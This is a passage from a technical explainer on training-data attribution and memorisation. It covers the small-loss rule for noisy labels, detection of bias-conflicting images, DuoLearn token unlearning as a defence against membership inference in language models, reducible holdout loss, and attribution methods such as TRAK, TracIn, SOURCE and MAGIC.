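- The smaller data set was not responsible, because removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before.
- Nor did the removal simply free up space in the network for memorising other images. Filling the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100 did not protect the remaining ones.
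- The effect persisted after they deleted 5,275 duplicates from the data.

When removing outliers exposes another image to the attack, a few similar images among those removed seem to account for most of the effect. For ten newly exposed images that had no duplicates, removing all 5,000 outliers raised the attack's advantage over guessing from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing just 25 well-chosen outliers for each image produced more than half of that rise.

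A self-influence ranking therefore holds only for the data set used to compute it. Removing the top-ranked images changes the scores of the rest, and deleting one person's images can expose another person's data.

### The small-loss rule for noisy labels

Before the network has fitted all its training images, losses still differ widely between them. In *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021) gave random labels to 20,000 MNIST digits and trained a small network on the whole set. Test accuracy peaked after about 20 passes through the data, when the network had fitted the real labels but hardly any of the random ones. Accuracy then declined as the network fitted the random labels too.

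They traced the difference in speed to the gradients. Digits with typical shapes and correct labels have similar gradients, so a training step for one also lowers the loss on the others. The gradients of randomly labelled digits are much less similar. The network makes some progress on both kinds of digit from the start, but much more on the typical ones.

This is the basis of the small-loss rule, which treats images with low loss as correctly labelled and leaves out the others. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes the rule as widely adopted. However, correctly labelled images can also have a high loss. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) explains that a low loss threshold discards many correctly labelled but difficult images, while a high one lets in many mislabelled images. The paper proposes tracking how the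 network's confidence in each class changes for each image during training. Confidence in the given label typically rises faster than confidence in any other class only when the label is correct. Adding this test to existing selection methods improved their results.

Difficult images can be more useful than easy ones. Liu and colleagues estimated self-influence by training only part of a network on each image and comparing it with the part that was never updated on that image. They then trained networks on equal-sized sets of easy and difficult CIFAR-10 images. Training on the difficult set greatly improved performance on the easy set, but training on the easy set barely improved performance on the difficult one.

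In a skin-lesion data set with 20% label noise, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that a small-loss method discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes early in training, and final accuracy on both classes was zero. In the most common class, the correctly labelled images had clearly lower losses than the mislabelled ones, so the method worked as intended.

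How well discarding high-loss images works depends largely on how many images are mislabelled and how many are rare but correct. Suppose 20% of the images are mislabelled, 2% are rare but correct, and both groups have high loss. Discarding both groups removes ten bad labels for every good image, which is probably worthwhile unless the rare images are the ones that matter. If 1% are mislabelled and 10% are rare, the same rule removes ten good images for every bad label. Feldman and Zhang think that common image collections are closer to the second case, with many rare types and few wrong labels.

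Self-influence, like loss, does not distinguish mislabelled images from rare ones. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" has high self-influence because the other training images lead the model to predict "dog", but so does a correctly labelled photograph of an unusual dog. In Feldman's theory, a network often cannot distinguish useful rare examples from useless outliers using the training data alone, so it has to memorise both to do well. Their effects on other images can separate them, since training on the unusual dog helps the model classify similar dogs and training on the mislabelled one does not. Measuring these effects requires enough reliably labelled held-out images to include the rare types.

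### Bias-conflicting images

High loss can also come from a misleading pattern in the rest of the data. The Waterbirds data set consists of photographs of birds on artificial backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. The other 5%, such as a landbird over water, are called bias-conflicting because a network that relied on the background would get them wrong.

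Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse what this does to the loss in a simplified model of a two-class network. Let $\alpha$ be the share of images with matching backgrounds, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the background and the bird as features. If

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

then early in training every matching image has an expected loss below $\log 2$, the loss of a coin flip, and every bias-conflicting image has one above it. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the background only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. An unmistakable landbird over water then gets a higher loss than an obscure one over land. Any score that rises with the loss has the same problem.

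A high loss is useful for finding bias-conflicting images. In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) compared four scores for detecting them: loss, gradient size, estimated influence on the training set as a whole, and self-influence. They ranked all the training images by each score and took as many from the top as there were bias-conflicting images. Precision is the share of the selected images that were bias-conflicting.

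Plain self-influence did poorly, with a precision mostly below 25%. Jung and colleagues' explanation is that a seagull in a desert, unlike a mislabelled image, still looks like what its label says. Once a network has learned from other images what seagulls look like, it can classify this one without having trained on it, so removing it has little effect. They therefore kept the network dependent on the misleading feature when computing self-influence, by stopping training after five passes through the data, before the network had learned much about the birds themselves, and by using a loss function that gives more weight to easy examples.

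The table gives some of the precision figures, in percent. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour usually matches its label, and in Corrupted CIFAR-10, a photograph's type of distortion usually matches its label. Both columns come from networks trained for five passes through the training data, so the difference between them is due to the changed loss function.

| Data set | Share bias-conflicting | Self-influence, ordinary loss | Self-influence, changed loss |
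|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 31.9 | 92.1 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 63.3 | 38.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.2 | 60.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 50% | 58.7 | 71.8 |

Random selection would give a precision equal to the share in the second column, so 58.7% in the last row is barely better than chance. The changed loss function usually helped, but it made detection much worse on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% bias-conflicting images. Like Dorseuil and colleagues, they applied the influence formula only to the last layer. The failure of Feldman and Zhang's last-layer shortcut may matter less here, because the earlier layers had little time to memorise individual images in five passes.

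They used the scores from three differently initialised networks to select images, keeping those that ranked in the top 100 of their class for all three. They then fine-tuned an ordinary trained network for 100 steps on these images and a random sample of the others, with the sample given a tenth of the weight. Learning from Failure, an earlier method in the same comparison, uses the loss of a deliberately biased network to determine which images get more weight. For Waterbirds, the table below shows accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The other rows show accuracy on test sets without the bias.

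| Data set | Share bias-conflicting | Ordinary training | Weights from loss | Fine-tuning on images with high self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 71.8 | 89.1 | 75.9 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 96.3 | 94.3 | 96.8 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 20.5 | 25.3 | 26.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 40.2 | 46.2 | 49.3 |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 68.7 | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 90% (no bias) | 76.0 | 63.4 | 73.6 |

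Self-influence gave better results than loss in five of these six rows, by a wide margin on Waterbirds, but loss did much better on Colored MNIST with the fewest bias-conflicting images. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because the loss method weights examples during training while the self-influence method fine-tunes a finished network. Applying the self-influence fine-tuning to networks already trained with loss-based weights raised their accuracy in all six settings.

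When there was no bias to correct, fine-tuning lowered performance by 2.5 points, and the loss-based weights lowered it by nearly 13. Selecting 2,000 images per class instead of 100 prevented the drop from fine-tuning, but an engineer would need some idea of how biased the data are to know which number to use.

Loss can also measure an image's difficulty better if its sources are separated. Fazla and Hashemi first train a network to rely on the background, by repeatedly giving more weight to the images with the lowest loss. They then train a second network to learn what the background does not explain. They give each image two scores, its accumulated loss in each network, so an obscure bird is no longer rated easy just because its background matches. They used these scores to select 10% of the Waterbirds images, and an ordinary network trained on that subset had 11.33% higher worst-group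 accuracy than one trained on the full set.

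## Choosing text tokens to learn or unlearn by their loss

Comparing two models' losses can also show why a language model predicts part of a text well. After training on the sentence "Flight KX417 has been delayed", a model may have a low loss on both "been" and "KX417". Almost any model would give "been" a high probability after "has", but a model that wasn't trained on the sentence would be unlikely to predict "KX417". Only the low loss on the flight number is therefore evidence that the model was trained on the sentence.

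Tran and colleagues used this difference to design DuoLearn, a way of training language models to resist membership inference. DuoLearn learns some tokens and unlearns others in the same training run, whereas some other methods weight tokens when unlearning from a finished model.

### How DuoLearn selects tokens

Whoever trains the model first sets aside some texts of the same kind and trains a reference model on them, with the same architecture as the main model. Each token's score is its loss under the model in training minus its loss under the reference model:

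$$s(t_i) = -\log P(t_i \mid t_{<i};\theta) + \log P(t_i \mid t_{<i};\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the calibrated loss of a single token. With the settings that Tran and colleagues used for GPT-2, each training step goes as follows:

1. Rank the tokens in the batch by score.
2. Put the 60% with the highest scores in the set of hard tokens, $T_h$.
3. Put the 20% with the lowest scores in the set of memorised tokens, $T_m$, but leave out any whose score is above a threshold $\tau = 0$.
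4. Take a gradient descent step on the combined loss $L(T_h) - \alpha L(T_m)$, with $\alpha = 0.8$.

Because of the minus sign, a descent step on the combined loss is an ascent step on the loss of the memorised tokens. The remaining tokens are left out of the loss but still serve as context for the others.

Without the threshold, the method would unlearn a fifth of the tokens in every batch. That would make little sense at the start of fine-tuning, when the reference model has already trained on similar texts and probably predicts most tokens better than the main model.

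Some made-up probabilities for the flight sentence show the effect of the baseline.

| Token | Probability, model in training | Probability, reference model | Training loss | Calibrated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "been" | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| "KX417" | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.51 | −6.40 |
| "delayed" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.61 | +0.41 |

Unlearning the tokens with the lowest training loss would start with "been". The model would get worse at ordinary English and still have the flight number memorized. Calibrated loss ranks the flight number first by a wide margin.

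### What the difference measures

Calibrated loss is a crude comparison of a model that trained on a text with one that did not. To see how crude, let $\theta_{-z}$ be the parameters after training on everything except the text $z$. Then

$$s(z) = \big[\ell(z;\theta) - \ell(z;\theta_{-z})\big] + \big[\ell(z;\theta_{-z}) - \ell(z;\theta_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The first bracket is the text's self-influence with the sign reversed. The second compares the reference model with the retrained model, neither of which was trained on the text, and would be zero if they predicted it equally well. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) makes the same assumption when it uses the reference model's loss on an example to estimate the loss that would remain after training on all the other examples. It adds that the estimate improves as the reference model is trained on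 more data.

The second bracket is rarely zero, because the two models learned from different texts and may differ in the amount of training and in random seed. It also includes the effect of near-duplicates. In the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, records with four near-copies had low self-influence, because the copies made up for the record when it was left out of training. A reference model that has seen none of the five would give such a record a high loss, so the record's calibrated loss would be strongly negative. That is a useful warning that the target model may repeat the record, but it overstates what this one copy contributed.

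In one experiment, Tran and colleagues deliberately made the second bracket larger by using the original pretrained model as the reference, without fine-tuning it on similar texts. DuoLearn still reduced the success of membership inference, but the model's perplexity on test texts became much worse. This is probably because the pretrained model had not learned the general patterns of the new texts, so tokens looked memorised even if any suitably fine-tuned model would predict them, and DuoLearn unlearned them. The reference model does not have to be very good, though, since increasing its training set from 1,000 to 3,000 texts brought little benefit.

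A token's score also includes what the model being trained learned from the surrounding words, because the reference model has seen neither the token nor the rest of its text. Tran and colleagues found that DuoLearn selected some tokens for unlearning throughout training. The model had become good at predicting these tokens without ever learning them directly, which Tran and colleagues attribute to their connections with other tokens.

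### Membership inference with and without the baseline

Tran and colleagues measured the success of membership inference by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack rates a randomly chosen member as more likely to be in the training set than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 3,000 Wikipedia texts, going through them 20 times. An attack based on raw loss then had an AUC of 0.577, while one based on calibrated loss had an AUC of 0.967. Before fine-tuning, the same attacks scored 0.473 and 0.513, so the members were not simply easier texts. At one false alarm per 100 non-members, the raw-loss attack detected 1.8% of the members and the calibrated-loss attack detected 57%.

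The advantage of subtracting a baseline was smaller on a collection of news articles, where it raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.855. There was no advantage at the strict threshold, where both attacks detected about 3% of the members. Subtracting a baseline therefore improves the ranking a lot on average, but does not always identify particular members with confidence.

Much of the signal comes from rare tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning, the calibrated losses of common tokens mostly lay between −0.5 and 0.5, while those of rare tokens ranged from −5 to 2. Similarly, in image classifiers, the images with high memorisation scores are mostly unusual.

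Tran and colleagues also tried selecting tokens by raw loss. As training went on, the training loss fell but perplexity on test texts rose. They suggest that the method was unlearning the wrong tokens, which fits the example of "been". However, the method also made the model concentrate on tokens with high raw loss, many of which may have been unpredictable for any model, and this could have caused some of the rise in perplexity.

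### DuoLearn compared with ordinary fine-tuning and DPSGD

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DPSGD), the standard way to protect training data, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. This provably limits how much any one example can affect the outcome of training, a guarantee that DuoLearn does not provide.

The table gives perplexity on test texts, followed by the AUC of the attack based on calibrated loss. The language models Pythia and Llama-2 have 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 124 million. The attacker's reference model and DuoLearn's were trained on different texts.

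| Model and texts | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPSGD | DuoLearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 12.7 / 0.967 | 18.5 / 0.536 | 13.6 / 0.463 |
| Pythia, Wikipedia | 6.4 / 0.985 | 7.8 / 0.524 | 6.6 / 0.485 |
| Llama-2, Wikipedia | 3.8 / 0.936 | 4.5 / 0.516 | 4.0 / 0.440 |
| GPT-2, news | 21.9 / 0.855 | 26.0 / 0.513 | 23.7 / 0.495 |
| Pythia, news | 11.9 / 0.857 | 13.3 / 0.531 | 12.7 / 0.460 |
| Llama-2, news | 6.3 / 0.798 | 6.8 / 0.538 | 6.4 / 0.482 |

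DuoLearn raised perplexity by 2% to 9% over ordinary fine-tuning, and DPSGD raised it by 8% to 46%. The two methods protect about equally well against an attacker who notices when the attack's guesses are usually wrong and reverses them. Tran and colleagues consider DuoLearn's protection slightly better because its AUCs are lower, but an AUC below 0.5 means that the attack tends to rank members below non-members. Reversing the guesses would turn an AUC of 0.440 into 0.560. DuoLearn overshot 0.5, much as gradient ascent on the bus sentences moved $p$ past the value that retraining would give.

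DuoLearn was also likely to do well on this test, because it raises the most negative calibrated losses. It still did well against a stronger attack, in which the attacker gives the victim a model to fine-tune and later uses the original version as the baseline. That attack had an AUC of 0.911 after ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 and 0.499 after DuoLearn. DuoLearn centred the calibrated losses of rare and common tokens around zero but slightly widened their spread, so an AUC near 0.5 does not mean that the model treats each token as if it had never trained on it.

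Most of the protection against the attack seems to come from unlearning. Training on the hard tokens alone slightly improved perplexity but only marginally reduced the attack's success.

Tran and colleagues also pretrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens, using 10% of the data for the reference model. DuoLearn lowered the attack's AUC from 0.930 to 0.548, and the share of members detected at a 1% false alarm rate from 38% to 4%. The loss on evaluation texts rose from 3.003 to 3.244, which is a 27% increase in perplexity, from 20.1 to 25.6. This is a far larger increase than in fine-tuning, though they describe the degradation as minimal. Training also took 22% longer.

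### Reducible holdout loss

The score itself comes from work on speeding up training. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, wanted to find the training examples that would most reduce a model's loss on held-out data. Training on each candidate to find out would take far too much compute. They used Bayes' rule to turn the problem around. For a Bayesian model that has so far trained on $D_t$, a candidate example $(x, y)$ and a held-out set $D_{ho}$ with inputs $x_{ho}$ and labels $y_{ho}$,

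$$\log p(y_{ho} \mid x_{ho}; D_t \cup (x,y)) - \log p(y_{ho} \mid x_{ho}; D_t) = L[y \mid x; D_t] - L[y \mid x; D_t, D_{ho}]$$

The left side is how much training on the candidate would improve predictions on the held-out data, and the right side is how much training on the held-out data would reduce the loss on the candidate. The two are equal, so one extra model trained on the held-out data is enough to score every candidate.

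We can check this with the bus sentences. A Bayesian model that starts with no preference between values of $p$ and sees the eight "late" and two "early" sentences gives "late" a probability of 9/12 and "early" 3/12. Let the candidate be another "late" sentence and the held-out data one "early" sentence. Training on the candidate would lower the probability of the held-out "early" from 3/12 to 3/13, which lowers its logarithm by 0.08. Training on the held-out sentence instead would lower the probability of the candidate from 9/12 to 9/13, which also lowers its logarithm by 0.08.

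For neural networks, Mindermann and colleagues had to approximate. They replaced Bayesian inference with ordinary training, and they replaced the last term with the loss of a model trained only on the held-out data:

$$L[y \mid x; D_t, D_{ho}] \approx L[y \mid x; D_{ho}]$$

This means the reference model never needs updating during training. They call the resulting score the reducible holdout loss. They also used a smaller reference model to save compute. On a set of handwritten digits with some wrong labels, they compared the rankings with those from a version of the formula that needs much more compute. The rank correlation was about 0.75 after the switch to ordinary training, 0.63 after they stopped updating the reference model, and 0.51 after they made it smaller. The final score is therefore only a moderately accurate approximation of the quantity in the derivation.

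It was accurate enough to make a large difference when some labels were wrong. The table shows final test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each training step used the top tenth of a larger random batch.

| Selection rule | Correct labels | 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87% | 85% |
| Highest training loss | 90% | 28% |
| Highest reducible holdout loss | 91% | 91% |

Choosing examples by high training loss worked well when the labels were correct. When some labels were wrong, it mostly selected the mislabelled images. The reference model could not predict the wrong labels either, so subtracting its loss from the training loss gave those images low scores. On Clothing-1M, a set of over a million photographs with labels from the web, selecting by this difference needed 2 passes through the data to match the best accuracy random selection reached in 50.

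Rare examples also have a high loss under the reference model and so get low scores. Mindermann and colleagues mostly consider this an advantage because such examples seldom matter for average test performance. However, they warn that it could disadvantage minority groups, and suggest training the reference model on unbiased data to avoid this.

The derivation supports DuoLearn's method for choosing tokens to learn, but not its method for choosing tokens to unlearn. It applies to examples the model has not yet trained on, and gives a reason to learn those with high scores. DuoLearn also uses low scores to find tokens the model has already memorised, and the evidence that low scores indicate memorisation comes from membership inference.

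### Selective token training

Tran and colleagues write that choosing whole texts this way is not effective for language models. They cite *No Train No Gain* (2023), which tested reducible holdout loss on language models and, in its main comparison, counted the compute used to choose examples as part of the training budget. A whole text may be too coarse a unit because it usually mixes tokens worth learning with tokens that are not.

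In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the score to single tokens. They continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on individual tokens. The loss fell noticeably for only 26% of the tokens. It was low throughout for 51%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%.

They then trained a reference model on high-quality mathematical texts and used only the 60% of tokens with the highest calibrated loss for training. Average accuracy on mathematical and scientific tests was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after training on all the tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training on 70% of the tokens raised the average from 55.8% to 66.2%.

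Part of this gain probably comes from the reference model's training data, which included problems written by a stronger language model. When Lin and colleagues instead trained the reference model on the same web pages and selected tokens by its loss and uncertainty, the average improved by only 2 to 3 points. The selection rule also changed, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a token's score depends heavily on which texts the reference model is trained on.

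### Forgetting the negative tokens in fine-tuning

Taheri Ghahrizjani, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting*, use a similar score to improve fine-tuning, with no privacy goal. They first fine-tune a copy of the base model on a separate part of the data. For every token in the rest, they compute what they call its influence:

$$\text{Inf} = \ell(\text{token};\theta_{\text{ref}}) - \ell(\text{token};\theta_{\text{base}})$$

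If the loss fell, they consider the token worth learning. They rank the tokens by how much their loss fell, then label the top 70% positive and the rest negative. They fine-tune the base model with gradient descent on the positive tokens and gradient ascent on the negative ones, steadily increasing the weight on the ascent from 0 to about 0.25 over the run.

Despite its name, this score is not an influence function. It uses no gradients or Hessian, and neither of the two models has been fine-tuned on the token. Mindermann and colleagues' formula justifies the score better. If $D_t$ is the pretraining data and $D_{ho}$ is the separate part, the fall in loss is the right-hand side of that formula, without the shortcut of training the reference model on $D_{ho}$ alone. The score is then a rough estimate of how much better the base model would predict the separate texts if it learned the token.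 This estimate applies only to the start of fine-tuning, because the scores stay fixed while the model changes.

*Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) had already used this score to discard tokens. The paper states that the difference in loss measures the token's quality if we trust the reference model to be better than the base model, but measures the quality of the reference model's training data if we trust the token instead.

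Taheri Ghahrizjani and colleagues compared unlearning the negative tokens with discarding them. The table shows average scores for Llama models of four sizes on five benchmarks of truthfulness, reading, logic, multilingual questions and arithmetic.

| Parameters | All tokens | Negative tokens discarded | Negative tokens unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30.4 | 32.4 | 34.9 |
| 3 billion | 46.9 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
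| 8 billion | 51.0 | 55.1 | 59.3 |
| 13 billion | 39.6 | 41.7 | 46.3 |

For the three smaller models, these figures use the best setting for each method, which was keeping 50% of the tokens when discarding and 70% when unlearning. When both methods kept 70%, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 with discarding and 52.2 with unlearning, so the different shares do not explain the gap. However, the weight on the ascent was tuned on the same benchmarks, which somewhat favours unlearning. The schedule for this weight also mattered, since the best constant weight gave only 49.6.

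These are good results for the whole procedure but weaker evidence that the score correctly identifies harmful tokens. Gradient ascent might help partly by preventing overfitting, whichever tokens it is applied to. Unlearning an equal number of random tokens would be a useful comparison.

The position of the cut-off is also puzzling. Taheri Ghahrizjani and colleagues report that dividing the tokens at zero made performance worse, although zero would be the natural cut-off if a negative score really marked a harmful token. They also report that 67% of the tokens had a positive score, so a cut-off at zero would be very close to their preferred 70%, and it is hard to see why such a small difference would matter.

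They list several limits. The method is sensitive to the size of the data set and its noise, works less well with few negative tokens, and needs a careful balance between learning and forgetting. They also say that results depend heavily on the settings, although their own tests on the 3-billion-parameter model suggest less sensitivity. With the share of positive tokens fixed at 70%, sixteen schedules for the ascent weight gave averages between 51.1 and 52.2, all above the result for discarding.

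Raw loss can still be a useful guide for some behaviours, even without a reference model to correct for each token's difficulty. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* found that leaving high-perplexity tokens out of the training loss while a model learns a new task preserved its performance on other tasks about as well as training on text written by a language model. Tokens with a high loss tend to have large gradients, so they probably disturb the rest of the model most, whether they are hard for every model or only for this one.

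## Predicting a model retrained without some of its data

The gains from choosing tokens by loss are only indirect evidence of what any one example contributed. A more direct test is to remove some training data, retrain the model, and see which scores predicted the new model's outputs.

Removing a single example is a poor way to test influence estimates for neural networks, because the effect is often smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared several influence estimates with retraining, and all of them did much worse when only one example was removed than when a large share of the data was. Researchers therefore usually remove many examples at once.

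### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced what has become the standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it for one query:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, often containing half of the examples.
2. Train several models on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs for the query.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
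4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the averaged outputs.

The rank correlation is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and −1 if they put them in reverse order. The final score is the average correlation over many queries.

In the small example of the bus sentences, removing one "late" sentence lowers the probability of "late" by 0.022, and removing one "early" sentence raises it by 0.089. So for the query "late", each "late" sentence gets a score of +0.022 and each "early" sentence gets −0.089. We can then refit the model on each of three subsets of five sentences.

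| Subset | Sum of scores for "late" | Sum of training losses | Probability of "late" after retraining | Probability of "early" after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 late | +0.11 | 1.12 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 late, 1 early | 0.00 | 2.50 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 late, 2 early | −0.11 | 3.89 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The contribution scores rank the subsets correctly, so their LDS is 1. Swapping two neighbouring subsets would have lowered it to 0.5. The LDS is also 1 for the query "early", where every score changes sign. The predicted gaps of 0.11 are only about half the true gaps of 0.2, but this doesn't affect the LDS because it is a rank correlation.

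The training losses get 1 for "early" and −1 for "late", which average to 0. Any score that gives an example the same value for every query, such as the size of its gradient, has this problem when the same data have opposite effects on different queries.

Random seeds can make a good estimate look bad. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use a formula for this from 1904. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance between the subsets' average outputs. With $R$ seeds per subset, an estimate whose true correlation is $\rho$ will appear to have

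$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

With half the data removed, the typical $\lambda$ was 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text but 3.43 for a small CIFAR-10 classifier. With five seeds per subset, a common choice, even perfect predictions for that classifier would score about 0.77. Vary and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from as few as two seeds per subset and correct the score for it. They also remove a bias that comes from using few subsets, after which 32 subsets gave as accurate a score as 96 had before.

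### Datamodels and TRAK

The most straightforward way to get a high LDS is to fit the scores to retrained models. Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, do this with a linear regression. One trains a model on each of $m$ random subsets $S_j$, records its output $f(S_j)$ for the query, and finds the list of scores $\beta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\beta^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f(S_j)\right)^2 + c\,\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

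Here $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ has a 1 for each example in the subset and a 0 for the rest, and the last term pushes most scores to zero. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation estimates, which compare the average output with and without each example, are a simpler version of the same idea. Datamodels predict well, but Park and colleagues note that fitting them may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models.

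Their own method, TRAK, aims for similar accuracy with far fewer:

1. Approximate the network by a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients.
2. Compress the gradients with a random matrix, which roughly preserves their dot products.
3. Score each example with a formula for logistic regression.
4. Average over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data.
5. Shrink the scores towards zero, so that small ones vanish.

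Before averaging, the score of example $i$ for a query $q$ is

$$\tau_i = \phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where $\phi_q$ and $\phi_i$ are the compressed gradients of the network's output on the two examples, $\Phi$ has the compressed gradients of all training examples as its rows, and $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label of example $i$. The first part closely resembles leverage, but for a pair of examples. Park and colleagues left out the factor that corresponds to $1/(1-h_i)$ because it made little difference in their tests.

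TRAK's score for a training example includes the factor $1-p_i$, which nearly equals the loss on that example when the loss is small. The score therefore tends to be low for an image the network has memorised. Averaging across networks should reduce this problem, because TRAK computes $p_i$ for every example in every network, including those trained without it.

On CIFAR-10, TRAK with 100 networks reached an LDS of 0.355. Its scores had a correlation of 0.26 with datamodel scores, compared with 0.03 for influence functions. Park and colleagues also used the scores to find training images whose removal would make a network misclassify a given test image. TRAK scores from 100 networks were about as effective for this as datamodel scores from 50,000 networks.

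They also trained a model to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained. The model's similarity score for the target image and caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 training pairs most similar to the target lowered it by only 0.11. Similarity to the target was therefore a much weaker sign of a training pair's contribution than its TRAK score.

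*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses where TRAK's errors come from when the model has fewer parameters than examples. The linear approximation introduces a substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy that separation. The formula for leaving one example out adds almost no error.

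### Following an example through training

TRAK and influence functions start from finished models. One can instead add up what an example did at each training step. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, uses the fact that a small gradient step on an example changes the query's loss by roughly the step size times the dot product of their two gradients. The practical version adds these products over a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

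$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{k} \eta_k\, \nabla \ell(q;\theta_k)^\top \nabla \ell(z;\theta_k)$$

where $\eta_k$ is the step size at checkpoint $k$. It needs no Hessian and little compute beyond the gradients, but Bae and colleagues describe its connection to removal as unclear. One reason is that later training can undo the effect of a step. Near $p = 0.8$, the average loss on the bus sentences has a second derivative of 6.25. If one extra step on a "late" sentence moves $p$ slightly upwards, each later step of size 0.1 multiplies the displacement by $1 - 0.1 \times 6.25 = 0.375$. After three steps only 5% of it remains, but TracIn counts the original step in full.

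Unrolled differentiation accounts for later training steps. Each time the example appears, it multiplies the example's gradient by the step size and then by $(I - \eta_t H_t)$ for every later step $t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch used at that step. The sum of these products over all appearances is the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the example's weight, up to sign and a factor of the batch size.

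When the curvature $\sigma$ and the step size $\eta$ are constant, the contributions of $K$ steps add up to the gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma}$$

After many steps this approaches $1/\sigma$, which gives the influence function. If training stops early or the loss is nearly flat, the value is close to $\eta K$, and the result resembles a sum of gradient products. For the bus sentences, $1/\sigma$ is 0.16 and a "late" sentence has a slope of −1.25, so the estimated effect of removing it is $0.16 \times (-1.25)/10 = -0.02$. The true effect is −0.022.

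Exact unrolling needs the model's state at every training step. Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, avoids this by dividing training into a few segments and treating the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. They used three segments and six checkpoints, which takes about six times as much compute as influence functions with the same approximate Hessian.

SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task when each method used a single training run. When each method was averaged over ten runs, SOURCE was still the best on every task except CIFAR-10. Its advantage was clearest when training was unfinished or had two stages with different data. In one test, models trained for only three passes through data in which 30% of the labels or target values had been corrupted. Influence functions did worse than TracIn in this test, and SOURCE did better than both.

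In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the derivative exactly by working backwards through the whole training run. They store some of the model's earlier states and recompute the others. This gives the effect of every training example on one query, and takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Fifty queries would therefore take as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes approximations that share computation between queries.

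One backward pass is enough if the behaviour being studied is an average over a whole test. In their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for estimating influence, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used MAGIC to find the training tokens that most improved a model's performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%.

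### How the estimates compare

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared four methods on 50 queries, using 400 retrained models. EK-FAC here means influence functions computed with a particular approximation of the Hessian, and TrackStar is a variant that also compresses the gradients.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run, once per query | 0.983 |
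| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

One recommendation is to use the method closest to full unrolling that the available resources allow, but storing compressed gradients makes more sense when there are many queries or the training set is very large.

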